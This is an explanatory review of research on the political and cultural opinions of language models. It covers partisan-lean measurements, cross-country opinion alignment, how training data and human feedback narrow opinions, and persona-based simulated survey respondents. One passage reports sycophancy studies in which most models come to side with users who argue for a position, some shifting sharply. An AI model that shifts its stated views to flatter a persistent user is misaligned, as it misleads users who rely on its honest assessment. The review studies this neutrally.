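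Another way to measure lean is to ask readers which side a reply favours. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans rated the replies 180,126 times. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's reply as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

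The researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reported in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok had the strongest left slant this time, and that Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable slant.

In June 2026, The Washington Post adapted the researchers' approach, classifying the arguments in each reply instead of asking readers. Its article, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), reported that even models marketed as conservative gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its replies and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent.

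AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* mentions that the Post's test limited replies to 30 words, which probably enlarged these numbers by leaving little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, rejects the methodology altogether. The word limit can't be the whole explanation, however, because Gemini included both sides under the same limit, and a model with room for only one argument could have chosen a conservative one more often than GPT-5.5, which did so once.

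*PoliticsBench* (2026) moves further from surveys by using role-play to draw out a model's values. It put eight models through 20 multi-stage scenarios and scored them from −100, for the most conservative ideals, to +100, for the most liberal. Seven of the eight scored between 19 and 39, among them Claude at 25, Gemini at 28, GPT at 29 and DeepSeek at 37. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this was not significantly different from zero. No model's score moved by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last.

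AI companies' own tests are much more favourable. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) set the goal of ChatGPT having no political bias in any direction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*, OpenAI tested for five faults with 500 prompts on 100 topics. The faults included dismissing the user's viewpoint and presenting a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT replies showed political bias. ChatGPT could still lean strongly on political questions, since most of what people ask it presumably has nothing to do with politics.

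Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether a model treats opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. A model could score high by writing equally good essays for both sides on request and still take the liberal side whenever a survey forced it to choose.

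Hall objects that both companies used their own models as graders. His group found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content. A grader that made these errors would misplace the centre. They also found that closed models, whose developers don't release their parameters, were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight ones.

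### What "left-leaning" means under each instrument

The results for three models show how much the instruments disagree.

| Measure | Grok | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings of slant, published May 2025 (Harrison) | Second most left-leaning | Near neutral | Near neutral |
| Readers' ratings of slant, late summer 2025 (*AI's Political Architecture*) | Most left-leaning | No noticeable slant | |
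| Role-play, 2026 (*PoliticsBench*) | Slightly conservative, not significant | Liberal | Liberal |
| Approval by each side, 2026 (Stray and colleagues) | Almost equal | Higher among liberals | |
| Arguments given, June 2026 (The Decoder) | Left more often than right | Both sides in 93% of replies | Only the left in 70% of replies |

Some of this is real change, because the rows cover different versions of each model. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. But version differences can't explain all of it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations, some of which put Grok with the left-leaning majority, while another found it the only right-leaning model of eight. The same paper describes DeepSeek as centrist by default, with biases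 about particular political figures and organisations.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared the same models with three sets of people, so version changes can't explain the differences between their comparisons. The models answered the voter survey and voted on 1,221 bills from Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most liberal models compared with voters, but one of the most conservative when it voted as a member of Congress, and among the nearest to the centre when it voted as a justice. One likely reason is that the two parties' voting records in Congress barely overlap, so a model that departs from the Democratic line on a minority of bills falls between the parties and looks moderate. Most voters mix liberal and conservative answers, so a model that mixes them less looks partisan by comparison.

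Whether a model appears to lean left or right also depends on where the centre is placed. Aldahoul and colleagues analysed single issues on a scale from 0, the average strong Democrat, to 1, the average strong Republican, and found the median voter near 0.30. A model halfway between the two parties' strongest supporters would be to the right of the median voter. Popular answers can also look partisan. On Pew's question about legal access to guns, a model that always gave the majority's answer would be 24 points from the Democrats and 61 from the Republicans, so a comparison with the parties would count it as left-leaning.

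The centre of the Political Compass Test is not based on the views of any population. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the test's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a formula to the results. Of the 62 propositions, 18 affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Someone who always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic scale and 4.36 points towards authoritarian on the social scale, where the maximum is 10. A model that picks the first option regardless of the proposition could therefore appear to have authoritarian politics.

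To separate such habits from content, Debevc and colleagues gave the test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order, and averaged over reversed orders and labels. Most models still came out economically left-wing and socially libertarian, which matches the common finding under a much more careful test than usual. But the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format all changed the scores substantially. The smallest models scored near the centre, as random answers would after this averaging. Larger models scored further out, at least partly because their answers depended more on what the propositions said. A centrist score may therefore mean that a model has moderate views or that its answers hardly depend on the propositions.

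Readers' ratings avoid the arbitrary zero, but they measure how a reply affects people who have their own views. Harrison gives the example of an Alibaba model that called for abolishing the death penalty because it allows no second chance. The reply mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and readers saw it as left-leaning. Leaving out an argument can make a reply seem slanted even when every sentence in it is true, and a survey answer would not reveal the omission. Approval differs from perceived slant, because people can dislike a reply for including the other side at all. Stray and colleagues found that on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percentage points lower for a balanced reply, which gave each side one paragraph, than for a reply on their own side.

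Despite these differences, there is good evidence that most American models have a modest to strong liberal lean. It appears in survey answers, in role-play, and in ratings by both Democrats and Republicans, and these methods share few weaknesses. How strong the lean is, and whether Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek share it, depends on the measurement method and the model version.

### When the model knows something about the user

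Researchers usually test models with no conversation history, but a chatbot may draw on earlier conversations with its user. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) measured the effect of this memory just before the US midterm elections. 160 people in five states asked the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each reply from −3, favouring the Democrats, to +3, favouring the Republicans. Because the study compares replies to the same questions, a consistent left or right bias in the judges would have little effect on the result.

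With memory on, replies moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. This is a small effect from a preliminary analysis. ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice, so the difference came mainly from what the replies emphasised. Even when a question names no group, the model may also receive clues about the user's politics, and its reply then partly reflects those clues.

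Arguing with a model has a much larger effect. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared how often 13 models sided with a user who asked for their opinion and with one who argued for a side. The median rate was 50.0 percent when the user asked and 78.9 percent when the user argued. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 21.1 to 86.8 percent. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not shift toward the user. For most of the others, the default opinion is a less reliable guide to what the model says once a user argues with it.

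### Countries and languages

American surveys cannot show how a model's opinions compare with those of people in other countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA for that comparison in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers, at Anthropic, gave the questions to one of the company's feedback-trained models and compared the probability it assigned to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose that answer. They measured similarity with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which, unlike the alignment score, ignores the order of the options.

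The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers did not resemble those of any country's respondents. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

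Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. For the six countries they tried, the answers generally became most similar to those of the country named, a larger improvement than OpinionQA had found for American groups. Some individual answers were still badly wrong. About 31 percent of Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when asked about Russians, so it went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. It gave a probability of 0.5 percent to "morally acceptable", which 42 percent of Russians chose.

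When Durmus and colleagues asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were still closest to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans. The model had translated the questions itself, and native speakers had checked the translations.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 World Values Survey questions from 66 countries and regions. They asked each model to state the percentage for each answer option, then compared these with the survey results using the alignment score. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 with the United States and 0.89 with Chile, but only 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar. On a four-option question, the gap between 0.90 and 0.79 means that answers would have to move about a third of a step further,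 on average, to match the survey results. Although DeepSeek-R1 comes from a Chinese company and handles Chinese well, it was not especially close to China, and its scores followed much the same pattern as GPT-4's.

Liu and colleagues also compared each country with the average of all the countries' answers. This average matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia more closely than DeepSeek-R1 did, even though all three were among the countries the model matched best, so their high scores are weak evidence that the model reflects those countries in particular. The researchers also asked for percentages without naming a population, so the answers may be closer to a guess about people in general than to the Assistant's own opinion.

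In this study, changing the language did help. The average score with China rose from 0.81 to 0.84 when the questions were in Chinese, and the score with Germany rose from 0.84 to 0.86 when they were in German. Across ten countries, eight models and three kinds of prompt, switching to a local language improved the match in more than 82 percent of cases. Telling the models in English to answer as Chinese people also raised the average score with China to 0.84, and giving the same instruction in Chinese raised it to 0.86. For GPT-5, though, naming the country had a larger effect than changing the language. It raised the score with China from 0.83 to 0.90, while using Chinese alone raised it to 0.86.

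These results contradict those of Durmus and colleagues less than they seem to. Durmus and colleagues tested whether the speakers of a language became the people most similar to the model, while Liu and colleagues tested whether the match improved at all. A country's match can improve by two or three hundredths and still leave it far down the ranking. Liu and colleagues also used the survey's official translations, more recent models and stated percentages, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

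A better match does not necessarily mean that a model has different opinions for different cultures. Debevc and colleagues gave models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages and found that the language significantly affected the scores. They interpret the shifts as drift around a common position and found no sign of distinct cultural reasoning. The test has no national samples for comparison, so it cannot show whether the scores drifted towards the views of each language's speakers. Liu and colleagues' scores suggest that models' answers often do move slightly towards those views.

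## How training text and human feedback shape those opinions

A model's default opinions may come from its training text, from the people who rated its answers, or from the rules its developer gave those people. Researchers have studied the later stages of training in controlled experiments, but most of the evidence about the training text is correlational.

### Who writes the text

A base model learns to predict documents, so a view counts once for each document that expresses it, however many people hold it. People who write a lot online therefore influence the model more than people who write little.

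*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the sources that developers of early language models relied on most: Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. Women and rural residents are underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors, and a small number of people write most of its content. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In an open copy of that collection, 1 percent of the websites supplied 75 percent of the documents, led by the BBC and The Guardian. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were male, 59 percent were aged 18 to 29, and 43 percent were liberal and 19 percent conservative.

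Reddit has grown since then, but its users are still unrepresentative. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found that 26 percent of US adults use it. The share is about 40 percent among college graduates and 15 percent among people with a high school education or less. Men, Democrats and adults under 30 are also more likely to use it than other Americans.

Developers then filter the web pages they collect. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas tended to get higher quality scores. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points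 higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. A filter like this can remove much of a community's writing without screening for opinions.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political leaning of training text directly. They sampled documents from the training data of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the pre-training documents leaned left or right, and among these there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles the classifier found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones.

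The researchers then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting guides, covering eight policy areas such as migration and welfare. The models tended to support the policies that their training documents supported, with an average correlation of 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as its later versions, but less strongly.

This fits the idea that base models absorb the politics of their training text, but it is weak evidence that the text causes their opinions. Each correlation is based on eight data points. The four collections of pre-training text were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's opinions would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Training the same model on politically different text would be a stronger test.

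A slight left lean in base models is compatible with their closeness to moderates on OpinionQA, which may only reflect how divided moderates are.

### Who rates the answers

OpenAI hired contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI for InstructGPT, the feedback-trained version of GPT-3 that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary survey, and 19 replied. About three quarters were under 35, one was between 55 and 64, and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent, and Americans 17 percent. The 21 OpenAI raters who answered a similar survey two years earlier were more likely to be white and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

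OpenAI also chose the InstructGPT contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked sample answers, and the researchers used a rough cutoff of 75 percent agreement with their own judgements. Recruiting older contractors would therefore not have guaranteed a wider range of judgements.

OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched the opinions of well-educated, liberal people, whom the raters resemble. Santurkar and colleagues note the similarity but do not conclude that the raters caused the match, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or raters behind its commercial models. OpenAI's published survey results cover the raters' age, education and nationality but not their politics, so whether the raters were liberal is unknown. Raters cannot explain why base models also matched people over 65 poorly, because those models were trained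 without human feedback. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models, so feedback training does not always move a model towards the opinions of liberal graduates.

### What the developer tells the raters

Raters' choices depend on their instructions as well as their own opinions. OpenAI's instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined harm to include denigrating members of certain groups or using biased language against them. The rating form also had a box for answers that expressed a moral judgement. In borderline cases, raters were to consider which answer they would prefer from a customer assistant. A rater who agreed with a hostile remark about immigrants would still have had to mark it down, so the instructions could shift a model's answers on immigration whatever the raters' own views.

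It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's instructions to raters shaped the models' opinions, because the company revised the instructions throughout the project. Raters put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Researchers can't isolate the effect of any single rule by studying the finished models.

A rule that models follow in conversation may also fail to carry over to surveys. Developers encourage feedback-trained models not to take a stance on contentious issues, but Santurkar and colleagues found that these models rarely chose "Refused" in OpinionQA, with rates as low as 1 to 2 percent.

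### Why rewards narrow the answers

Feedback training raises the reward a model's answers receive, but penalises the model for moving away from the version it started from. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) write this penalty as β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Raising β keeps the model closer to its starting version and gives the reward less influence.

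If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the result is:

trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) state the same result in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* but use β for the reciprocal of this number.

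Suppose a model starts with a 60 percent probability of giving answer A and a 40 percent probability of giving answer B. If A's reward exceeds B's by 4β, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(4), or about 54.6. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 82 to 1, which gives A a probability of 98.8 percent and B 1.2 percent. If B's reward were higher by the same amount, A would almost disappear, even though it was originally the more common answer.

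| Reward difference divided by β | Probability of A if A has the higher reward | Probability of A if B has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 2.7% |

A small difference in reward is enough. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so a difference of 0.08 reaches the bottom row. In the standard model of preferences, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward, so a difference of 0.08 gives a probability of 52 percent. An almost even split among raters can therefore become near-unanimity in the model. This result assumes complete training, which real training may not reach, but it shows that a model can lose a common opinion even if no rater finds that opinion unacceptable.

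OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was as narrow as the formula predicts. On most OpinionQA questions it put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option, and it expressed 99 percent approval of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues point out that it matched the most common answers of liberals and moderates, so someone who looked only at those answers would have judged it highly representative of Democrats, even though it reproduced almost none of the disagreement among them.

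To test the effect of training pressure directly, Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of everyday value conflicts, such as personal independence against the needs of the group. The models chose that side more often on neutral questions as training went on or as the penalty weakened. The effect carried over to questions about work and family, which they had kept out of the training data.

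The models also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to that side. Training them only to recognise this restored much of the ability and left their default opinions mostly unchanged. A developer might therefore be able to keep a model's default opinions firm without making it unable to represent other views. However, these experiments used deliberately one-sided training, and the feedback used to train commercial chatbots is more mixed.

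### Base models compared with their trained versions

In August 2026, Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with the assistant versions built from them. They used 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey, each with four answers. The models had to represent the public as a whole and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

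Each model wrote replies as if it were a survey participant, and another language model matched those replies to Pew's options. Each model also estimated the percentages directly. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 3 is the maximum.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, assistant | Estimation, base | Estimation, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
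| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

All three base models emulated the public and every group better than their assistant versions did. Two of the three assistants did worse than random answers, which would split evenly across the four options and have an error of 0.582. Measured by shared word pairs, the assistants' replies to a question also overlapped with one another 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' replies did, even though the researchers had turned up the randomness of the assistants' word choice. The assistants roughly doubled the differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70 percent of their real size.

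The assistants were better at estimation in the two larger pairs and about equal in the smallest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest error, 0.267. Asking a strong assistant for estimates is therefore the best choice for a researcher who needs only percentages. A base model is the better choice for someone who needs individual replies, for example to pilot an interview.

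The base models' advantage at emulation is less impressive on a measure that ignores the order of the options and so gives no credit for near misses. On that measure, they beat an even split across the options in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Their prompts also differed from those given to the assistants, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the base models beat the assistants in every comparison.

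Feedback training may also reduce diversity on non-political subjects. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, with one model in each pair given feedback training. They asked simulated people which colour they associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. If people have different ideas of a word, answers should vary more between people than between one person's two attempts. On this measure real people scored 15.8, and every model scored much lower. Feedback training reduced the models' scores by 0.5 on average.

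In another task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that people had more than one concept of each animal or politician. For real people, this probability was 43 percent for animals and 69 percent for politicians. Feedback training lowered it by about 8 percentage points for the models. In both tasks, the Gemma pair was an exception to the general decline.

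These results are stronger evidence about AI feedback than about human feedback, because in four of the five pairs the preferences came from another AI model. The fifth pair used human feedback, but the researchers left its base model, Llama 2, out of both analyses because it gave so many invalid answers. The drop in the colour task was also small compared with the gap between the models' scores and human scores, so most of the missing diversity was already missing before feedback training.

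### Separating the stages

Comparing finished models from different companies shows little about what causes their opinions. The eight models in *PoliticsBench*, for example, differed in training text, raters and developers' rules all at once. Comparing a base model with its assistant version holds the training text constant, but does not separate the effect of the example answers the model copied from that of the preferences it learned afterwards.

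Bhatia and colleagues studied these two steps separately. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved copies during training, and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The example answers had a large effect early in training. When a Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral replies about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, it became 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. Both changes matched the training data, since about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of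 those in Alpaca were supportive. WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking a position, so one developer's choices about contested topics can spread to models that others train on its chatbot's replies.

Further training on two widely used sets of preferences changed the models' opinions much less. Most of the changes Bhatia and colleagues report for three topics were 10 points or less, but one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, so "minimal", their word for the effect, is a little too strong. The changes were probably small because the preferred and rejected answers in these sets differ mainly in style and length, and seldom in the position they take.

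The researchers then made 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite positions. With PPO, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the models' opinions still barely changed, because the penalty kept the models close to their starting point. Their opinions changed more when the researchers weakened the penalty by reducing β, as the formula predicts. Another method, DPO, greatly strengthened positions a model already held, but training a model toward the opposite position only partly reversed its opinion. If this holds for larger models, the example answers that OpenAI's contractors wrote may have shaped InstructGPT's opinions more than their rankings did.

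Training a model to copy examples can also exaggerate an imbalance in them, even without any reward. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used OpinionQA questions whose most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and trained three base models on each set using five methods. On the questions the training covered, all five methods made the models more one-sided than the examples. For instance, a model trained on 70 percent Democratic answers sided with Democrats more than 70 percent of the time.

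The narrowing happened even when the models only copied examples, so the reward formula cannot fully explain it. It was weakest when training ended with GRPO, which compares the rewards of several answers the model has just written. It also shrank when the models reasoned before answering.

An imbalance can be hard to undo. Training a Llama model to copy a balanced set of examples made it treat the parties equally again, but DPO with a balanced set barely changed it. Some models that started with a strong lean stayed unbalanced after GRPO, whatever mixture of opinions the researchers used.

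The lean also spread to other models through data that contained no opinion questions. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite leans answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, including one of school mathematics problems. They then trained smaller models on the answers. In every case, the smaller model moved towards the views of the model it had learned from. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers may therefore pass on its opinions, even after removing every political question from the data.

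## How models are asked to answer as a group, and what they use

Researchers who want a model to answer as Republicans or retired people usually give it a persona prompt that lists several traits. The answers may depend on all of the traits, mainly on one, or partly on how the traits are worded.

### From a real respondent to a simulated one

*Out of One, Many* set the pattern that most later studies follow. The researchers took real people from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of American voters, and did the following for each of them:

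1. Take the respondent's answers about themselves, such as race, sex, age, party, ideology and church attendance.
2. Write these answers as a short first-person biography.
3. Add the start of a sentence about the election, such as "In 2016, I voted for".
4. Read and rescale the probabilities that GPT-3 gives to the two main candidates.
5. Repeat this for every respondent and combine the results.

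The people come from a survey because a model's training text does not represent the population. If b stands for a biography and v for an answer, the simulated share giving that answer is:

share(v) = sum over all b of P(b) × P(v | b)

The survey supplies P(b), how common each kind of person is, and the model supplies P(v | b), how such a person would answer. Suppose a model gives Republicans a 95 percent chance of voting for Donald Trump and Democrats a 5 percent chance. If the model also generated the voters, and 30 percent were Republicans and 70 percent Democrats, Trump would get 32 percent of the vote. With equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, he would get 50 percent. The method therefore corrects for some groups having written more of the training text than others, but only if the model accurately predicts how each kind of person answers.

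The final step is to choose how to combine the model's probabilities into a result for the group. If the model gives each of 100 similar people a 70 percent chance of choosing one candidate, averaging the probabilities gives that candidate 70 percent of the vote, while counting each person's most likely answer gives the candidate 100 percent.

Simulating one person's answers to a whole questionnaire is harder, because the answers have to be consistent with each other. If a researcher asks each question separately, the model has no access to the simulated person's earlier answers. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) therefore included up to three of those answers in each prompt. They used 100 questions from the World Values Survey and 100 from ANES, and tested six models.

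They then matched each real respondent to the simulated person with the closest answers. The score is the distance within which 95 percent of real respondents have a match, divided by the same distance when the matches come from a second sample of real people, so a score of 1 is as close as real people get. The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on ANES. Drawing each answer independently from the real frequencies scored 1.16 and 1.25, even though it ignores how one person's answers are related. A Gaussian copula scored 1.04 and 1.09.

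These baselines had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same respondents. But even with their answer frequencies corrected using the same data, all the models did worse than the copula, so they also combined answers in ways that real people do not. Including all of a person's earlier answers improved every model's score, but still none did as well as the copula.

### Ways of describing the person

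The same traits can go into a prompt in several forms. The table shows how each might describe a 52-year-old Republican woman.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Earlier survey answer | A question about party, with "Republican" already given as the answer |
| First-person biography | "I am a woman. I am 52 years old. Politically, I am a Republican." |
| Second-person biography | "You are a 52-year-old woman and a Republican." |
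| Third-person record | "Respondent profile. Age: 52. Sex: female. Party: Republican." |
| Instruction to pretend | "Answer the next question as if you were a 52-year-old Republican woman." |

A first-person biography suits a base model such as GPT-3, which continues the text. Researchers often address assistants as "you". A third-person record changes the task slightly because the model then reports someone else's answer, which is closer to estimating the answer than to emulating the person.

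Recent prompts often combine these forms. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the prompt tells the model it is a resident of Baltimore, then lists a real resident's profile and answers to a 2025 survey before asking new questions. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) tells the model to answer strictly from the persona's point of view. It also asks the same questions without a persona, as a baseline for measuring the persona's effect.

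Some researchers add details that the survey did not collect. *From Risk Perception to Behavior* (2026), a simulation of how people protect themselves in a pandemic, gave anonymous respondents invented Chinese names and turned age ranges into exact ages, so someone aged 20 to 30 might become 24. These details make the biography more lifelike, but a model may associate a name or an exact age with opinions that the real person does not hold. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) instead has a model write a second-person description from someone's survey answers, and forbids it to invent a job, a city or a number of children.

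Santurkar and colleagues found that naming a group in the prompt helped only a little on OpinionQA, even when they kept the best of three prompt formats for each question. Kumagae and Kaneko randomly assigned each simulated person one of three instructions and one of three persona formats, and shuffled the order of the traits, so that no single prompt's quirks would affect every answer. This method does not show which prompt is most accurate.

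### The case for simulated respondents

*Out of One, Many* introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a model reproduces the relations between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in particular human groups. The researchers proposed four criteria:

- People cannot tell the model's responses from human ones.
- People who read a response can infer the traits in the biography behind it.
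- The response follows naturally from the biography in content, tone and form.
- The relations between traits, opinions and behaviour match those found in human data.

To test the first two criteria, they had GPT-3 list words describing Democrats and Republicans, as people in an earlier survey had done. Readers judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists to be written by a person. To test the last criterion, they gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to all but one question, in the form of an interview, and had it supply the missing answer. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly each pair of answers was related. The simulated and human values differed by only 0.026 on average.

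The vote predictions gave the most striking numbers.

| Election | Republican share in ANES | Republican share from GPT-3 | Respondents matched | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 0.94 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have memorised the 2020 votes. It predicted individual votes more accurately for 2020 than for either earlier election, but it predicted the overall result less accurately. This is possible because the overall result also depends on which way the errors go. If a model gets 11 percent of voters wrong and most of the errors favour one candidate, its estimate of that candidate's share will be several points too high.

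Predicting votes is also an unusually easy test of simulation, because the biography gave the person's party and almost all strong partisans vote for their own party's candidate. GPT-3 correctly predicted the 2020 votes of nearly all strong partisans but only about half of independents, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers removed traits from the biographies, they found that party predicted the vote better than ideology, although no single trait accounted for all of GPT-3's accuracy. The study is good evidence that GPT-3 could predict how American partisans vote, but weaker evidence that a model can predict opinions on which a party's members disagree.

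### How much depends on party

Opinions on policy are a harder test. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had models answer as the 17,673 participants in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, who had taken positions on 30 policy issues. The paper is an unfinished draft. Its abstract mentions 18 models, but its table of results for individual respondents lists 30, from large commercial models to ones that run on a laptop.

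The most accurate model, one of Anthropic's, predicted 72 percent of the individual answers correctly, and the least accurate predicted 61 percent. Always choosing the public's more popular position on an issue would have been right about 57 percent of the time, so the best model made about a third fewer errors than that rule.

To find out which traits the models used, Shor and colleagues fitted the same regression to the real and simulated answers and compared the weight on each trait. On every issue, the simulated answers depended heavily on party. The researchers found much less evidence that the models used the other traits accurately. They also cite work by James Bisbee and colleagues in which simulations became less accurate when the prompts left out party and ideology.

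It is reasonable for a model to use party, since party predicts opinions on these issues, but the models' estimates of what party members think were inaccurate. Estimates of policy support from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were off by an average of 10 percentage points for all respondents, 18 for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. The overall error would have been about 21 points if the errors for the three groups had always gone in the same direction, so much of the error cancelled out. In every model, the median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats.

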